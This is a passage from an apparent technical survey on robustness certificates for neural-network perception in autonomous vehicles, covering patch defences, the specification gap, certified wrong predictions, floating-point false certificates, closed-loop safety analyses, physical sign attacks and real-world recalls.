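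Their results depend heavily on the tolerance. When they allowed errors of up to 10 degrees in rotation and 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes, they certified 99 percent of the images that were acceptable to begin with, for brightness changes of up to two grey levels. With a tolerance ten times stricter, only 97 of the 200 original images were acceptable, and 7 of those 97 (7 percent) were certified. Random testing found no violation in 89 percent of the 97, which suggests that the proof method accounts for much of the low certification rate.

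They also pasted people and vehicles into the pictures. When four altered pictures each had an object overlapping the aircraft, they certified 52 percent at the loosest tolerance. Blends represent this kind of change poorly. If a person stands in different places in two pictures, a blend of the two shows two translucent people, which no camera would record, and never shows the person standing halfway between those places.

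### Stickers

A sticker can have any colours, so it may be a huge change in every pixel norm, but it covers only part of the picture. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) take advantage of this in *PatchCleanser*. They assume a single patch, anywhere in the picture, that is no larger than a stated size. They then choose a set of masks so that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The procedure is as follows:

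1. Classify the picture once under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority's, leave it in place and add every other mask in turn. If the answer never changes, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority answer.

If the classifier labels a picture correctly under every pair of masks when there is no patch, the final answer is guaranteed to stay right after an attacker adds one. The classifier still gives the right answer under the mask that hides the patch, so a unanimous answer must be right. If the majority is wrong, that mask is in the minority, and it passes the second step because the patch stays hidden whichever mask is added. A mask that gives a wrong answer can't pass, because one of the added masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the right answer.

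On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9 percent clean accuracy and 62.1 percent certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2 percent of the picture. This is much better than any pixel-norm certificate has achieved at a perturbation size that matters on the road. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser runs the network at least 36 times per picture, and issuing a certificate takes 666 runs because every pair of masks must be checked. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) describes a faster method, which takes a vote among the network's predictions on partial views of the picture and needs two to five times as long as an ordinary network.

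The main weakness of these certificates is that they assume a limit on the size and number of stickers. If a road sign 75 centimetres across fills the picture, a square sticker covering 2 percent of it is about 11 centimetres wide. An attacker could easily use a bigger one, or several. Certifying against two stickers with 36 masks would mean running the classifier on every set of up to four masks, about 67,000 runs, and the classifier would have to recognise the sign with four parts hidden. Even so, unlike most pixel-norm certificates, these address an attack that somebody could really carry out.

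### The specification gap

The specification gap is the difference between what a proof establishes and what people need. A carmaker wants a pedestrian detector to answer "pedestrian" for every image in which a person would see a pedestrian. The certificates establish this only for the correctly classified test images and the versions of them that the certified changes can produce. The gap consists of all the other images in which a person would see a pedestrian.

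No formula defines P, so nobody can calculate how much of it C covers. A certificate for a picture of a man walking may cover the same picture tilted or brightened, but not a picture of a woman crouching to tie a shoe, or of the same man half hidden by a van.

Separate certificates also don't cover combined changes, so a network with one for rotation and another for brightness has none for a picture that is both rotated and changed in brightness. When Li and colleagues certified rotation together with brightness changes of up to 20 percent, certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 30.4 to 26.8 percent.

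Li and colleagues' results suggest that robustness to listed changes carries over at most slightly to unlisted ones. They tested the network trained for blur, shift, brightness and contrast on the most severe synthetic corruptions of ImageNet, including fog and snow. It classified 21.9 percent of the images correctly, compared with 18.3 percent for the ordinary network and 25.7 percent for one trained with AugMix, a data augmentation method that provides no certificates.

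### Can a generative model close the gap?

Wong and Kolter proposed learning the set of changes from data in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (2020), which is one possible answer to Mangal and colleagues' view that nobody can formally specify whether two images show the same thing. They train a generator on pairs of pictures of the same scene, for example under different lighting. The generator takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z, and produces a new version of the picture, g(x, z). A certificate then proves that the classifier gives the same answer for every z within a stated distance of zero. *GSmooth* (2022) similarly uses a trained network to approximate changes that are too complex for a formula.

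Mangal and colleagues object to relying on a second network because an attacker could fool both networks at once. This objection applies less directly to certificates that use a generator, because the generator defines a precise set of images before anyone attacks, and a proof about that set is valid even if the generator is poor. Researchers can therefore state and certify much richer changes than pixel norms allow.

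But the proof is useful only if the generator can produce the images the camera will record. Engineers can test this by taking new photographs and searching for the z that best reproduces each one. Some difference will always remain, and even an average of two grey levels per pixel value would put the photograph well outside current certified radii. The generator might also produce a picture in which the pedestrian has vanished, and a certificate would then require the wrong answer.

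Mangal and colleagues therefore seem right that general similarity can't be specified, but this is not a strong reason to prefer pixel norms. A generator replaces the pixel norm's exact set, which is plainly too small, with another exact set that might be about right. Whether it is right has to be tested, because it can't be proved by analyzing the classifier. Where a geometric formula exists, as it does for flat signs, it is a better choice than a generator because it leaves less to take on trust.

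### What adequate coverage would require

Engineers call the conditions in which a product is meant to work its operational design domain. Durand and colleagues say that verification has to handle a comprehensive range of changes within it. For a camera that reads road signs, a reasonable standard would have four parts:

1. Engineers list the physical causes of change, such as low sun, rain, dirt on the lens, vibration, viewing angle and worn paint.
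2. They measure the range of each cause on real vehicles, instead of choosing a range that the software can handle.
3. They certify the causes in combination, starting from pictures of every type of sign the car may meet.
4. They check the list against new recordings. A recorded frame counts as covered only if some starting picture and some certified setting reproduce it, with any remaining difference inside a certified pixel-norm radius.

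If 3,000 independently chosen frames all passed the last check, engineers could be 95 percent confident that at most about 0.1 percent of such frames fall outside the certificates. They would still need other evidence for the frames outside the certificates and for conditions absent from the recordings.

Current certificates would cover almost no real camera frames. Li and colleagues certified rotation and brightness together with a small leftover difference, to allow for changes that don't follow the formula exactly. On ImageNet, they allowed an L2 distance of 0.05 for this difference, but a camera's rounding to whole grey levels alone moves a picture by about 0.44.

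## Certified but wrong predictions, and proofs that miss rounding error

A certificate that covers the camera's image can still mislead the person relying on it. The proof shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The proof may also assume exact arithmetic, while the vehicle's computer rounds numbers.

### Certificates for wrong answers

Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate of size ε for an input x may belong to the correct class or an incorrect one, so its existence does not show whether anyone has attacked x. This follows from the definition of local robustness, which does not depend on the true class.

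Suppose a classifier ignores its input and answers "stop sign" at random 75 percent of the time. The formula for randomized smoothing then gives a certified radius of 0.67σ, or 0.34 at σ = 0.5. Every image gets this certificate, including pictures of cats, and the certificate is valid because the smoothed classifier always answers "stop sign". If one test image in ten shows a stop sign, the smoothed classifier is right 10 percent of the time.

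Experiments can measure how often real classifiers earn certificates for wrong answers, which the theorem does not establish. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, counted how many test images received certificates and how many of those the network classified correctly. The error rates in the table follow from these counts. Fashion MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, and EMNIST consists of handwritten letters and digits.

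| Test images | L2 radius | Errors among all predictions | Errors among certified | Errors among uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 10.9% | 4.9% | 42% |
| EMNIST (balanced) | 0.3 | 16.4% | 8.4% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 42.3% | 22.1% | 60% |

On ordinary test images, a certificate is decent statistical evidence that a prediction is right, but it is weak evidence on CIFAR-10, where more than one in five certified predictions were wrong. An attacker can also get a wrong prediction certified by pushing an image deep into the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues suggest that attacked images may tend to have smaller radii, since they often lie near a class boundary, and that an operator could use the radius to rank images by risk, though they add that no theory supports this.

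### Unfamiliar inputs

A deployed camera also sees things that belong to none of the classifier's classes. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, prove that almost any input gets a certificate once it is far enough from the training data. The proof applies to networks whose neurons replace negative results with zero, and it goes roughly as follows:

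1. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and its scores are linear within each region.
2. If someone multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. From then on, the gap between the top score and the others grows in proportion to the input, while a perturbation of fixed size can change the gap by only a fixed amount.
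4. At some point the gap is too large for the perturbation to close, so the certificate holds.

The toy network used earlier to explain bound propagation behaves this way. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, its score is 0.8 and its certified L2 radius is 0.4. At a = 60 and b = 40, its score is 80 and its radius is 40.

Franco and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures can't go this far because pixel values are capped. Their experiments are therefore more relevant to cameras than the theorem is. They trained networks on German traffic signs, then showed them CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers. They tested how well certified radii separated the signs from the other pictures, compared with four standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which use signals such as the network's confidence. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen sign ranks above a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture,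 so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

For an adversarially trained network, certificates scored 55 percent on the photographs and 70 percent on the house numbers, compared with 74 and 89 percent for the best standard detector. The difference was much larger for a network that had also trained on unrelated images to become unsure about them. All four standard detectors scored at least 97 percent, while certificates scored 19 and 34 percent. Scores that far below 50 mean the unfamiliar pictures usually had larger certified radii than the traffic signs. Franco and colleagues suggest this kind of training makes the network's output steadier around unfamiliar images. A network can be very unsure about a picture and equally unsure about everything near it, with the same class always slightly ahead.

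Certificates did better on simpler images. For one network trained on noisy handwritten digits, they scored 90 percent at separating digits from Japanese characters, about as well as the best detector. But an operator can't know in advance whether certificates will work this well, so a system that accepts only certified predictions still needs a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

### Using a missing certificate as a warning

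On familiar images, a missing certificate seems to be a useful signal, as Cullen and colleagues argue. Franco and colleagues tested small networks on ten classes of traffic signs and accepted a prediction only if it had at least a small certified radius. Accepted correct predictions fell from about 90 to 80 percent of all images, and accepted errors fell from about 8 to 2 percent. The check therefore rejected about 16 of every 100 images, six of which were errors.

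Missing certificates produce ten false alarms for every six real errors, so a car shouldn't brake hard over a single uncertified frame. It usually sees a sign in many frames, so it could wait for a certified one, and slow down or consult a map if none arrives. A hospital could send uncertified scans to a radiologist. A fleet operator could also track how often certificates are missing. If the rate on one vehicle rises from 16 to 40 percent in a day, the lens may be dirty, or the vehicle may be in conditions missing from its training images.

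However, a small certified radius becomes a less reliable warning of error as images change. For an adversarially trained network, Franco and colleagues found that a correct prediction had a larger certified radius than a wrong one 88 percent of the time on unmodified signs. This fell to 77 percent when they rotated the signs by up to 30 degrees, and to 54 percent when they rescaled them by factors between 0.1 and 1. Chance would give 50 percent. The network classified only 39 percent of the rescaled signs correctly.

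### Soundness in theory and in practice

The second problem comes from the way computers store numbers. Most neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can store 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. The order of additions then matters:

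(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both results are 1. A neuron may add up thousands of numbers, and engineers seldom choose the order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that the order on a graphics card depends on the software and the shape of the input. Some routines add partial results in an order that varies from run to run.

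*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its certificates are always true of the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they are true of every output the running network could produce. Suppose a network outputs "stop sign" whenever the sum above is positive. A verifier that proves the sum is exactly 1 is theoretically sound, but a computer that adds in the first order gets 0 and outputs "no stop sign". Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because it would only describe the exact network more accurately.

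### False certificates

An image's certificate is false if the running network gives a different class to some image within the certified radius. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found false certificates in networks that nobody had tampered with. They adjusted the brightness of images until a verifier could only just certify them, then searched for false certificates in 320 combinations of image and software routine. They found 82, including 32 from one fast routine with larger rounding errors.

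Jia and Rinard chose these pictures to be borderline. A less exact verifier, which issues a certificate only when there is some slack, certified none of the adjusted MNIST pictures. This suggests that the slack in most practical methods absorbs ordinary rounding errors. They could still get a false certificate from that verifier when they designed the network themselves.

Szász and colleagues added hidden parts to a digit classifier that made it behave normally on some computers and give wrong answers on others. One version classified 0.11 percent of digits correctly on a graphics card when it processed one image at a time, and 98.11 percent when it processed ten at once. They tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations. All eight detected the easiest of the four hidden behaviours, and four detected the next. None detected the hardest, or the one that depended on the number format,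 so none was sound in practice. The eight included β-CROWN, whose bounding method is part of the software that won the recent verification contests. The hardest behaviour did not appear on any of the eight computer set-ups they tried, but a sound verifier should still have ruled it out.

Murray asked whether Lipschitz certificates have enough slack to be safe, and tested the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025). This certifier calculates with exact fractions, and its code has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Murray still found false certificates for three ordinary networks, but only at L2 radii of about two millionths or less. Murray also searched ordinary 8-bit images at the standard radii and found no false certificates.

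The result changed when Murray assumed an attacker who controls the network's weights. Such an attacker can amplify the rounding errors without changing what the certifier measures. The altered MNIST network was still 98.3 percent accurate, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard radius. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9 percent of those issued.

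Randomized smoothing has a similar weakness. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a classifier that had certificates of radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image had an adversarial example within distance 1. For ordinary classifiers, they found no substantial difference between the usual certificates and ones that account for rounding.

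Programming mistakes can do more damage than rounding error. Tobler and colleagues found bugs in an earlier Lipschitz certifier by Klas Leino and others. For one altered digit classifier, the certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 percent at an L2 radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

### Remedies and their cost

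*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) shows that subtracting a constant from every certified radius is not a safe fix for rounding error in general, because the size of the error depends on the network and the data. In one case, an attack still worked after 0.1 was subtracted. The paper recommends interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This protects against rounding error in the certifier's calculation, but not in the network's.

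Murray's method covers both. For a margin m, a Lipschitz bound K and a radius ε, the usual test is m > Kε. Murray requires

m − Kε − E > 0,

where E is a limit on the rounding errors at the certified image and at every image within the radius. The toy network has m = 0.8 and K = 2, so at ε = 0.39 it passes the usual test by 0.02. If rounding could change the margin by 0.03, it would fail the new one. A larger K can't replace E, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

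The new test rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It lowered certified accuracy from 95.4 to 95.2 percent on MNIST and from 36.0 to 17.0 percent on CIFAR-10. Measuring the actual rounding error for each image with a 64-bit run before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5 percent. Each certificate took at most 16 milliseconds on a laptop. So far the method covers only simple, fully connected networks. It certified nothing with 16-bit numbers and lost no certificates with 64-bit numbers, but 64-bit arithmetic takes more memory and is usually slower.

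The 16-bit result is a problem for vehicles because small onboard computers often use short number formats to save time and memory. In *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026) found that the resulting errors were rare and hard to predict but significant. They propose raising the precision only where a calculation needs it, and are still developing the hardware. They also want to keep three copies of the most important digits, because radiation or a deliberate attack can flip a stored bit, and a proof about the original network would then no longer apply.

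Another approach is to fix the order of every calculation and verify that exact order. Szász and colleagues think a practically sound verifier will need strong assumptions of this kind. *TAO* (2025) notes that libraries with reproducible results exist, but that they are slower and take more engineering work. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network's numbers to widely spaced values, so that rounding the output removes any error. Researchers have done much less work on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones. For smoothing, Voráček and Hein's corrected procedure takes almost no extra time on images, because pixel values already come in whole steps.

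### Accidents and attacks

For accidental failures, wrong predictions matter far more than rounding error. In Murray's results, about one in ten CIFAR-10 test images was both certified and misclassified, while the search at standard radii found no rounding failures in unaltered networks. A false certificate also does harm only if the system encounters an image inside the certified radius, and fog or a change in lighting usually moves an image well outside it. The main exception is a network converted to a lower-precision number format, which may misclassify an ordinary image that the original network classified correctly.

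How useful rounding errors are to an attacker depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who can only put a sticker on a sign has little reason to study them, because a change larger than the certified radius is easier to make and may produce a certified wrong answer. Someone who supplies the network can exploit rounding much more effectively. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software reduced emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. A dishonest company could similarly obtain false certificates for a known test set. Rounding is therefore mainly a danger when a buyer or regulator uses certificates to decide whether to trust somebody else's network.

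### Checks that would close each gap

No proof about the network alone can show that its certified predictions are right, so engineers have to measure how often they are wrong. They should use labelled footage from the vehicle's own cameras and report the error rate among certified predictions separately. If 30,000 independent certified frames contained no errors, engineers could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about one in 10,000 in those conditions. The system should also run a detector for unfamiliar inputs on every frame and compare important predictions with a second sensor. Engineers should test the detector on objects that its developers did not use when building it.

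Rounding errors allow a more complete solution:

1. Engineers fix the hardware, number format, software version and number of images processed at once, and verify that configuration. They repeat the verification after every update.
2. They use a certifier that includes a limit on rounding errors, and reject any network for which that limit leaves too few certificates.
3. They prove the certifier's code correct or compare it with an independently written one, and attack certified images on the hardware that will go into the vehicle.
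4. A regulator that relies on certificates computes them itself, on images that the manufacturer has never seen.

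## Whether a more robust perception model makes the whole system safer

Even a certificate that allows for rounding error describes only one component. A car has other sensors, software that tracks objects from frame to frame, a planner that chooses a path, and a fallback for emergencies. Engineers call the complete running system a closed loop because the camera images affect the steering, which then affects the next images.

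A certificate prevents a crash only if a small change to the image would have flipped the prediction, nothing else in the car would have corrected the mistake, and the planner would have acted on it dangerously. If the car's map already includes a stop sign, a certified sign reader adds little safety. Certification could raise the risk, either because the certified network makes more ordinary mistakes or because the car brakes whenever a certificate is missing.

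Certificates can also lower risk when nobody is attacking. A controller that receives information about which predictions are certified can proceed on those and act more cautiously on the rest. The best evidence that certificates help is for this use.

### A robot that waits when it is unsure

In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024), Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues designed controllers for a simulated robot that has to avoid another moving robot. A small network predicts whether the two robots are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to move or wait. They first released the method in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022).

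The study compared controllers without checks on the network's predictions to controllers with one or both of two checks. The first check accepts a prediction if the network's adjusted confidence is at least 80 percent. The second is a Lipschitz certificate with an L2 radius of 0.05. For each version, the study measured how often predictions were wrong when they passed the checks and when they failed. Software then searched for controllers with at least a 90 percent chance of avoiding a collision and the best trade-offs between safety and journey time.

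When the network predicted no collision course, it was wrong 0.7 percent of the time if the prediction passed the confidence check and 4.0 percent of the time if the prediction failed it. The check helps because the controller can move promptly after a pass and wait more often after a failure.

The certificate gave clearly better trade-offs than no check, and slightly better ones than the confidence check. In a second application, a system that alerts inattentive drivers, the confidence check did much better than the certificate, and using both was only marginally better than confidence alone. The confidence check took as little as 0.2 milliseconds per prediction. Running both took up to 110 milliseconds, which is fast enough to monitor a driver but too slow for every frame of a 30-frame-per-second camera.

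This is the most direct evidence that certificates can make a whole system safer, but neither network used camera images. The robot's network received five numbers describing the other robot's position and motion, and the driver network used measurements such as heart rate and eye movement. Certificates should have their largest advantage over confidence checks under attack, because an attacker can often make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence, but neither application included an attacker.

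### Keeping an aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did analyse a system with a camera, the taxiing aircraft from Mitra and colleagues' survey. Boeing is developing this experimental system, whose network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

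A table of measured error probabilities stands in for the camera and the network, as in the survey. To build it, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into five zones (centre, near left, far left, near right and far right) and the headings into three groups, then counted TaxiNet's outputs on 11,108 images. For example, TaxiNet recognised a straight heading in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5 percent.

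A simple controller uses the estimates to choose between going straight, turning left and turning right, and a simple model of the aircraft gives its next position. Together they form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead is most likely to leave the taxiway within three steps as follows:

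1. TaxiNet's errors make the controller turn right instead of going straight. The probability is 0.266.
2. The aircraft is now right of the line and pointing right. The controller should turn left but goes straight, with a probability of 0.199.
3. The aircraft is now at the far right. The controller goes straight again, with a probability of 0.172, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.9 percent. Leaving on the left within three steps is far less likely. No airport would accept a risk this high, but the system is experimental and the five-zone model is crude.

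The model also shows how errors can compound. TaxiNet identifies the correct zone 84 percent of the time on the centre line, but only 36 percent at the far right and 25 percent at the far left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest this is because most of its training images came from aircraft following the line. A mistake that moves the aircraft off the line therefore makes another mistake more likely, which average accuracy on single images would not show.

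They then added a check that rejects an image when the network's internal values match patterns associated with large errors. About 82 percent of images passed, and on these, zone accuracy rose from 62 to 66 percent and heading accuracy from 70 to 76 percent. With the new probabilities, the risk of leaving the taxiway within three steps falls from 0.9 to 0.4 percent. A modest gain in accuracy more than halves the risk because the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after several mistakes in a row.

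Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that a robustness certificate could serve the same purpose as this check, but they could not use standard certification software, partly because TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of classes. The result is therefore good evidence for rejecting images on which the network tends to be wrong, but only indirect evidence for using certificates.

The analysis assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions do not change. It also treats each error as independent of the last, given the aircraft's position. When the check rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. The modeled chance of that is about one in 30 million, but in real fog all ten images might fail for the same reason.

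In Fan's *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), a similar model gave a robot a 93.51 percent chance of avoiding a collision. With the same controller, this fell to 78.78 percent after the perception errors were measured again on new data. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this sensitivity to the data by using separate error probabilities for each environment condition.

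### Why the link from robustness to accuracy is weak

The taxiway analysis supports Mangal and colleagues' claim that more accurate perception allows stronger safety proofs. Their other premise, that models tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are robust, describes only a correlation.

This correlation doesn't show that making a network robust on more inputs would make it correct on more of them. A clear picture is probably both easy to classify and far from a class boundary. Training a network to be robust on blurry pictures too may only make its wrong answers on them more stable.

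Certified training also usually lowers clean accuracy, and in the taxiway model lower accuracy would tend to make every wrong turn more likely. The correlation therefore supports using certificates to decide which predictions to trust more than it supports retraining a network so that more of its predictions can be certified.

### How accurate perception has to be

How strict a perception contract must be depends on the controller. Suppose that at each step a controller removes half of the aircraft's estimated distance from the centre line, wind can push the aircraft by up to 3 metres, and the estimate is wrong by at most E metres. An aircraft 8 metres from the line then ends the step at most

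8 − ½(8 − E) + 3 = 7 + E/2

metres away. It stays within 8 metres as long as E is no more than 2, so the contract is that perception must be accurate to within 2 metres.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lets the permitted error vary with the vehicle's true position and names the two conditions a contract must satisfy. Conformance means the real perception system stays within the permitted error in every state and environment the contract covers. Correctness means the vehicle is safe whenever the perception system stays within that error.

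A robustness certificate could help establish that a perception model conforms to its contract. Suppose TaxiNet is never wrong by more than 1.5 metres on unaltered images, and a certificate proves that no allowed pixel change can move its estimate by more than 0.4 metres. The total error is then at most 1.9 metres, which satisfies the contract. If the certificate allowed a movement of 0.6 metres, the bound would rise to 2.1 metres and the safety proof would fail. This approach would give engineers a reason to choose a particular certified radius, which most research on certificates does not provide. Luo and Liu's joint limit on keypoint errors comes close to this approach.

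In practice, engineers estimate from data how often the contract holds. About 15,000 samples give 95 percent confidence that the measured rate is at most one percentage point too high, according to the formula that Li and colleagues use. But the safety proof is valid only if the contract always holds. If each frame independently has a 1 percent chance of violating it, a 300-frame landing has a 95 percent chance of at least one violation. A single bad frame would rarely cause a crash, but the proof would no longer apply to that landing.

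Li and colleagues' method also narrows the range of conditions until it can prove the requirement or find a counterexample. For a prototype landing system, it showed that a low sun could make the landing unsafe. This result is probably more useful to an operator than a pixel-norm certificate, because it identifies when not to use the system.

Engineers can also start from the vehicle's requirement and work back to the perception model. *Pacti* (2023) calculates how often a car's detector must recognise pedestrians and other objects for the car to meet its safety requirement. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts by assuming that the taxiing aircraft's network can give arbitrarily wrong estimates. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), contracts built from data have supported rigorous proofs that a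 car stays in its lane.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned from data how far the true position might be from the estimate, and designed a controller that allowed for this error. In a test on a real quadcopter, this controller landed safely, while one without this information failed. Handling perception errors better improved the result without a more robust perception model.

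### Attacks on commercial sign recognition

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published sticker attacks could keep commercially available cars from recognising stop signs and speed limit signs. They used four recent cars from leading brands. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 never worked. The other two worked every time, both on the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was about 7 percent, compared with an average of 52 percent reported in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar recognition models.

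Part of the reason may be that cars store the signs they detect. Three of the four models kept a sign in memory until the car drove past it, even if the sign had been visible for as little as one second and then hidden for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once.

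Suppose a car remembers any sign it detects even once. It has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds half the time on each. The attack then has a 0.1 percent chance of hiding a real sign and a 99.9 percent chance of creating a false one. Consecutive frames are not really independent, so the true difference is smaller, but the system's memory can still matter more than the robustness of any single prediction. A certificate would add little protection against hiding attacks, which would rarely succeed anyway. Certifying most frames would not be enough to prevent false signs, because the attacker needs to succeed on only one uncertified frame.

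These results do not show that the cars are secure. Each combination had only three trials, at walking pace in good light, and the attackers had no access to the cars' software. The stop-sign failures also happened every time, so a certificate against stickers could help that car if it covered stickers of the size used.

### What went wrong on the road

Recalls and investigations show which failures have caused harm in ordinary use. In six prominent US cases from 2018 to 2025, the known causes include errors in perception, prediction and planning, but none was a deliberate attack on a perception model.

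In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other object. With each change, the system discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Perception was partly at fault, and a steadier label, even a wrong one, might have helped. But a certificate for one sensor reading does not guarantee the same label moments later, from a different distance.

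A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian in October 2023 after another car had thrown her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because of the flaw. Such a misclassification is a perception failure in a broad sense, but no existing certificate covers that kind of error.

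The case most relevant to cameras began in October 2024, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software. It followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Perception failure is the main suspected cause. Pixel-norm certificates would not cover image changes this large. A brightness certificate might cover mild changes in light but would not cover glare that erases part of the image.

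In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Thin barriers are hard to detect, so perception probably contributed, although the planner may also have misjudged them. If a network fails to detect a chain, a certificate for that frame would guarantee only that the network also misses the chain in slightly altered versions of the frame.

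Zoox recalled 270 robotaxis the same month, after one in Las Vegas wrongly predicted another car's movement and the two collided. Perception does not seem to have been the problem, and a robustness certificate for the perception model would not have covered the prediction.

Waymo recalled more than 3,000 robotaxis in December 2025 because they could pass stopped school buses. In an earlier incident in Atlanta, a robotaxi stopped beside a bus and then drove around it. Waymo said the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position. The car had evidently detected an obstacle, so the likely faults were an obstructed view and a bad driving decision. Certifying the perception model would not fix an obstructed view, because the camera never receives the missing information.

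Existing certificates would therefore probably have prevented none of the six accidents or recalls. These six well-known cases are not a random sample, and an attack could be mistaken for an ordinary detection failure if nobody kept the altered sign. Still, a manufacturer trying to prevent crashes like these would do better to start with bad visibility, tracking, prediction and the rules for stopping.

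### A comparison that would settle the question

Researchers should run the same vehicle with and without certified perception, keeping the planner, the other sensors and the fallback the same. A third version should use ordinary perception with a confidence check that rejects as many frames as the certificate does. Without this third version, researchers might credit the certificate with an improvement that came from driving more cautiously after any doubtful prediction. Engineers should tune the controller separately for each version, as Calinescu and colleagues did.

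Researchers should mainly measure failures of the whole system, such as collisions and lane departures, along with unnecessary stops and journey time. The tests should include ordinary driving, bad weather and attackers who know which defence the vehicle uses. If the vehicle with the ordinary perception model fails once in 1,000 simulated journeys, researchers would need about 47,000 journeys with each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the more robust model halves the failure rate. They could then repeat the most informative cases on a test track.

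The taxiway system would be an easy place to start. Researchers could retrain TaxiNet as a classifier with a Lipschitz bound, measure its errors with and without certificates, and put the results into the existing Markov model, which takes less than a tenth of a second to evaluate. If certified perception reduced failures in ordinary driving more than the confidence check did, there would be good reason to use it even where attacks are rare. If it helped only under attack, its value would depend on how often attacks happen and how much harm they cause.

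## Whether deployed perception systems rely on certificates

Nobody has yet compared the same vehicle with and without certified perception. The public record also contains no deployed perception system whose safety argument relies on certificates. A safety argument relies on certificates if removing them would leave a gap in it. A company that uses verification software to find bugs but justifies its product with flight tests does not rely on certificates in this sense.

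The table shows where the main public examples stood in December 2026.

| System | Status | Main safety evidence | Part played by robustness certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing-life network (ForMuLA) | Research demonstration, 2023 | Formal and statistical checks | Large, but the network does not read images |
| Runway alignment (GE, for the FAA) | Hypothetical design | Varied training data, input filter, three cameras | None |
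| Traffic detection (Daedalean) | Seeking approval | Separate test data, regulators' audits | None made public |
| Drone collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Published standard | Simulated encounters, flight tests | None, as the standard uses tables instead of a network |
| Robotaxis (Waymo) | In service | Hazard analysis, simulation, crash rates | None made public |
| Eye screening (IDx-DR) | On sale in the US since 2018 | Clinical trial | None made public |

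### Why aviation is the best place to look

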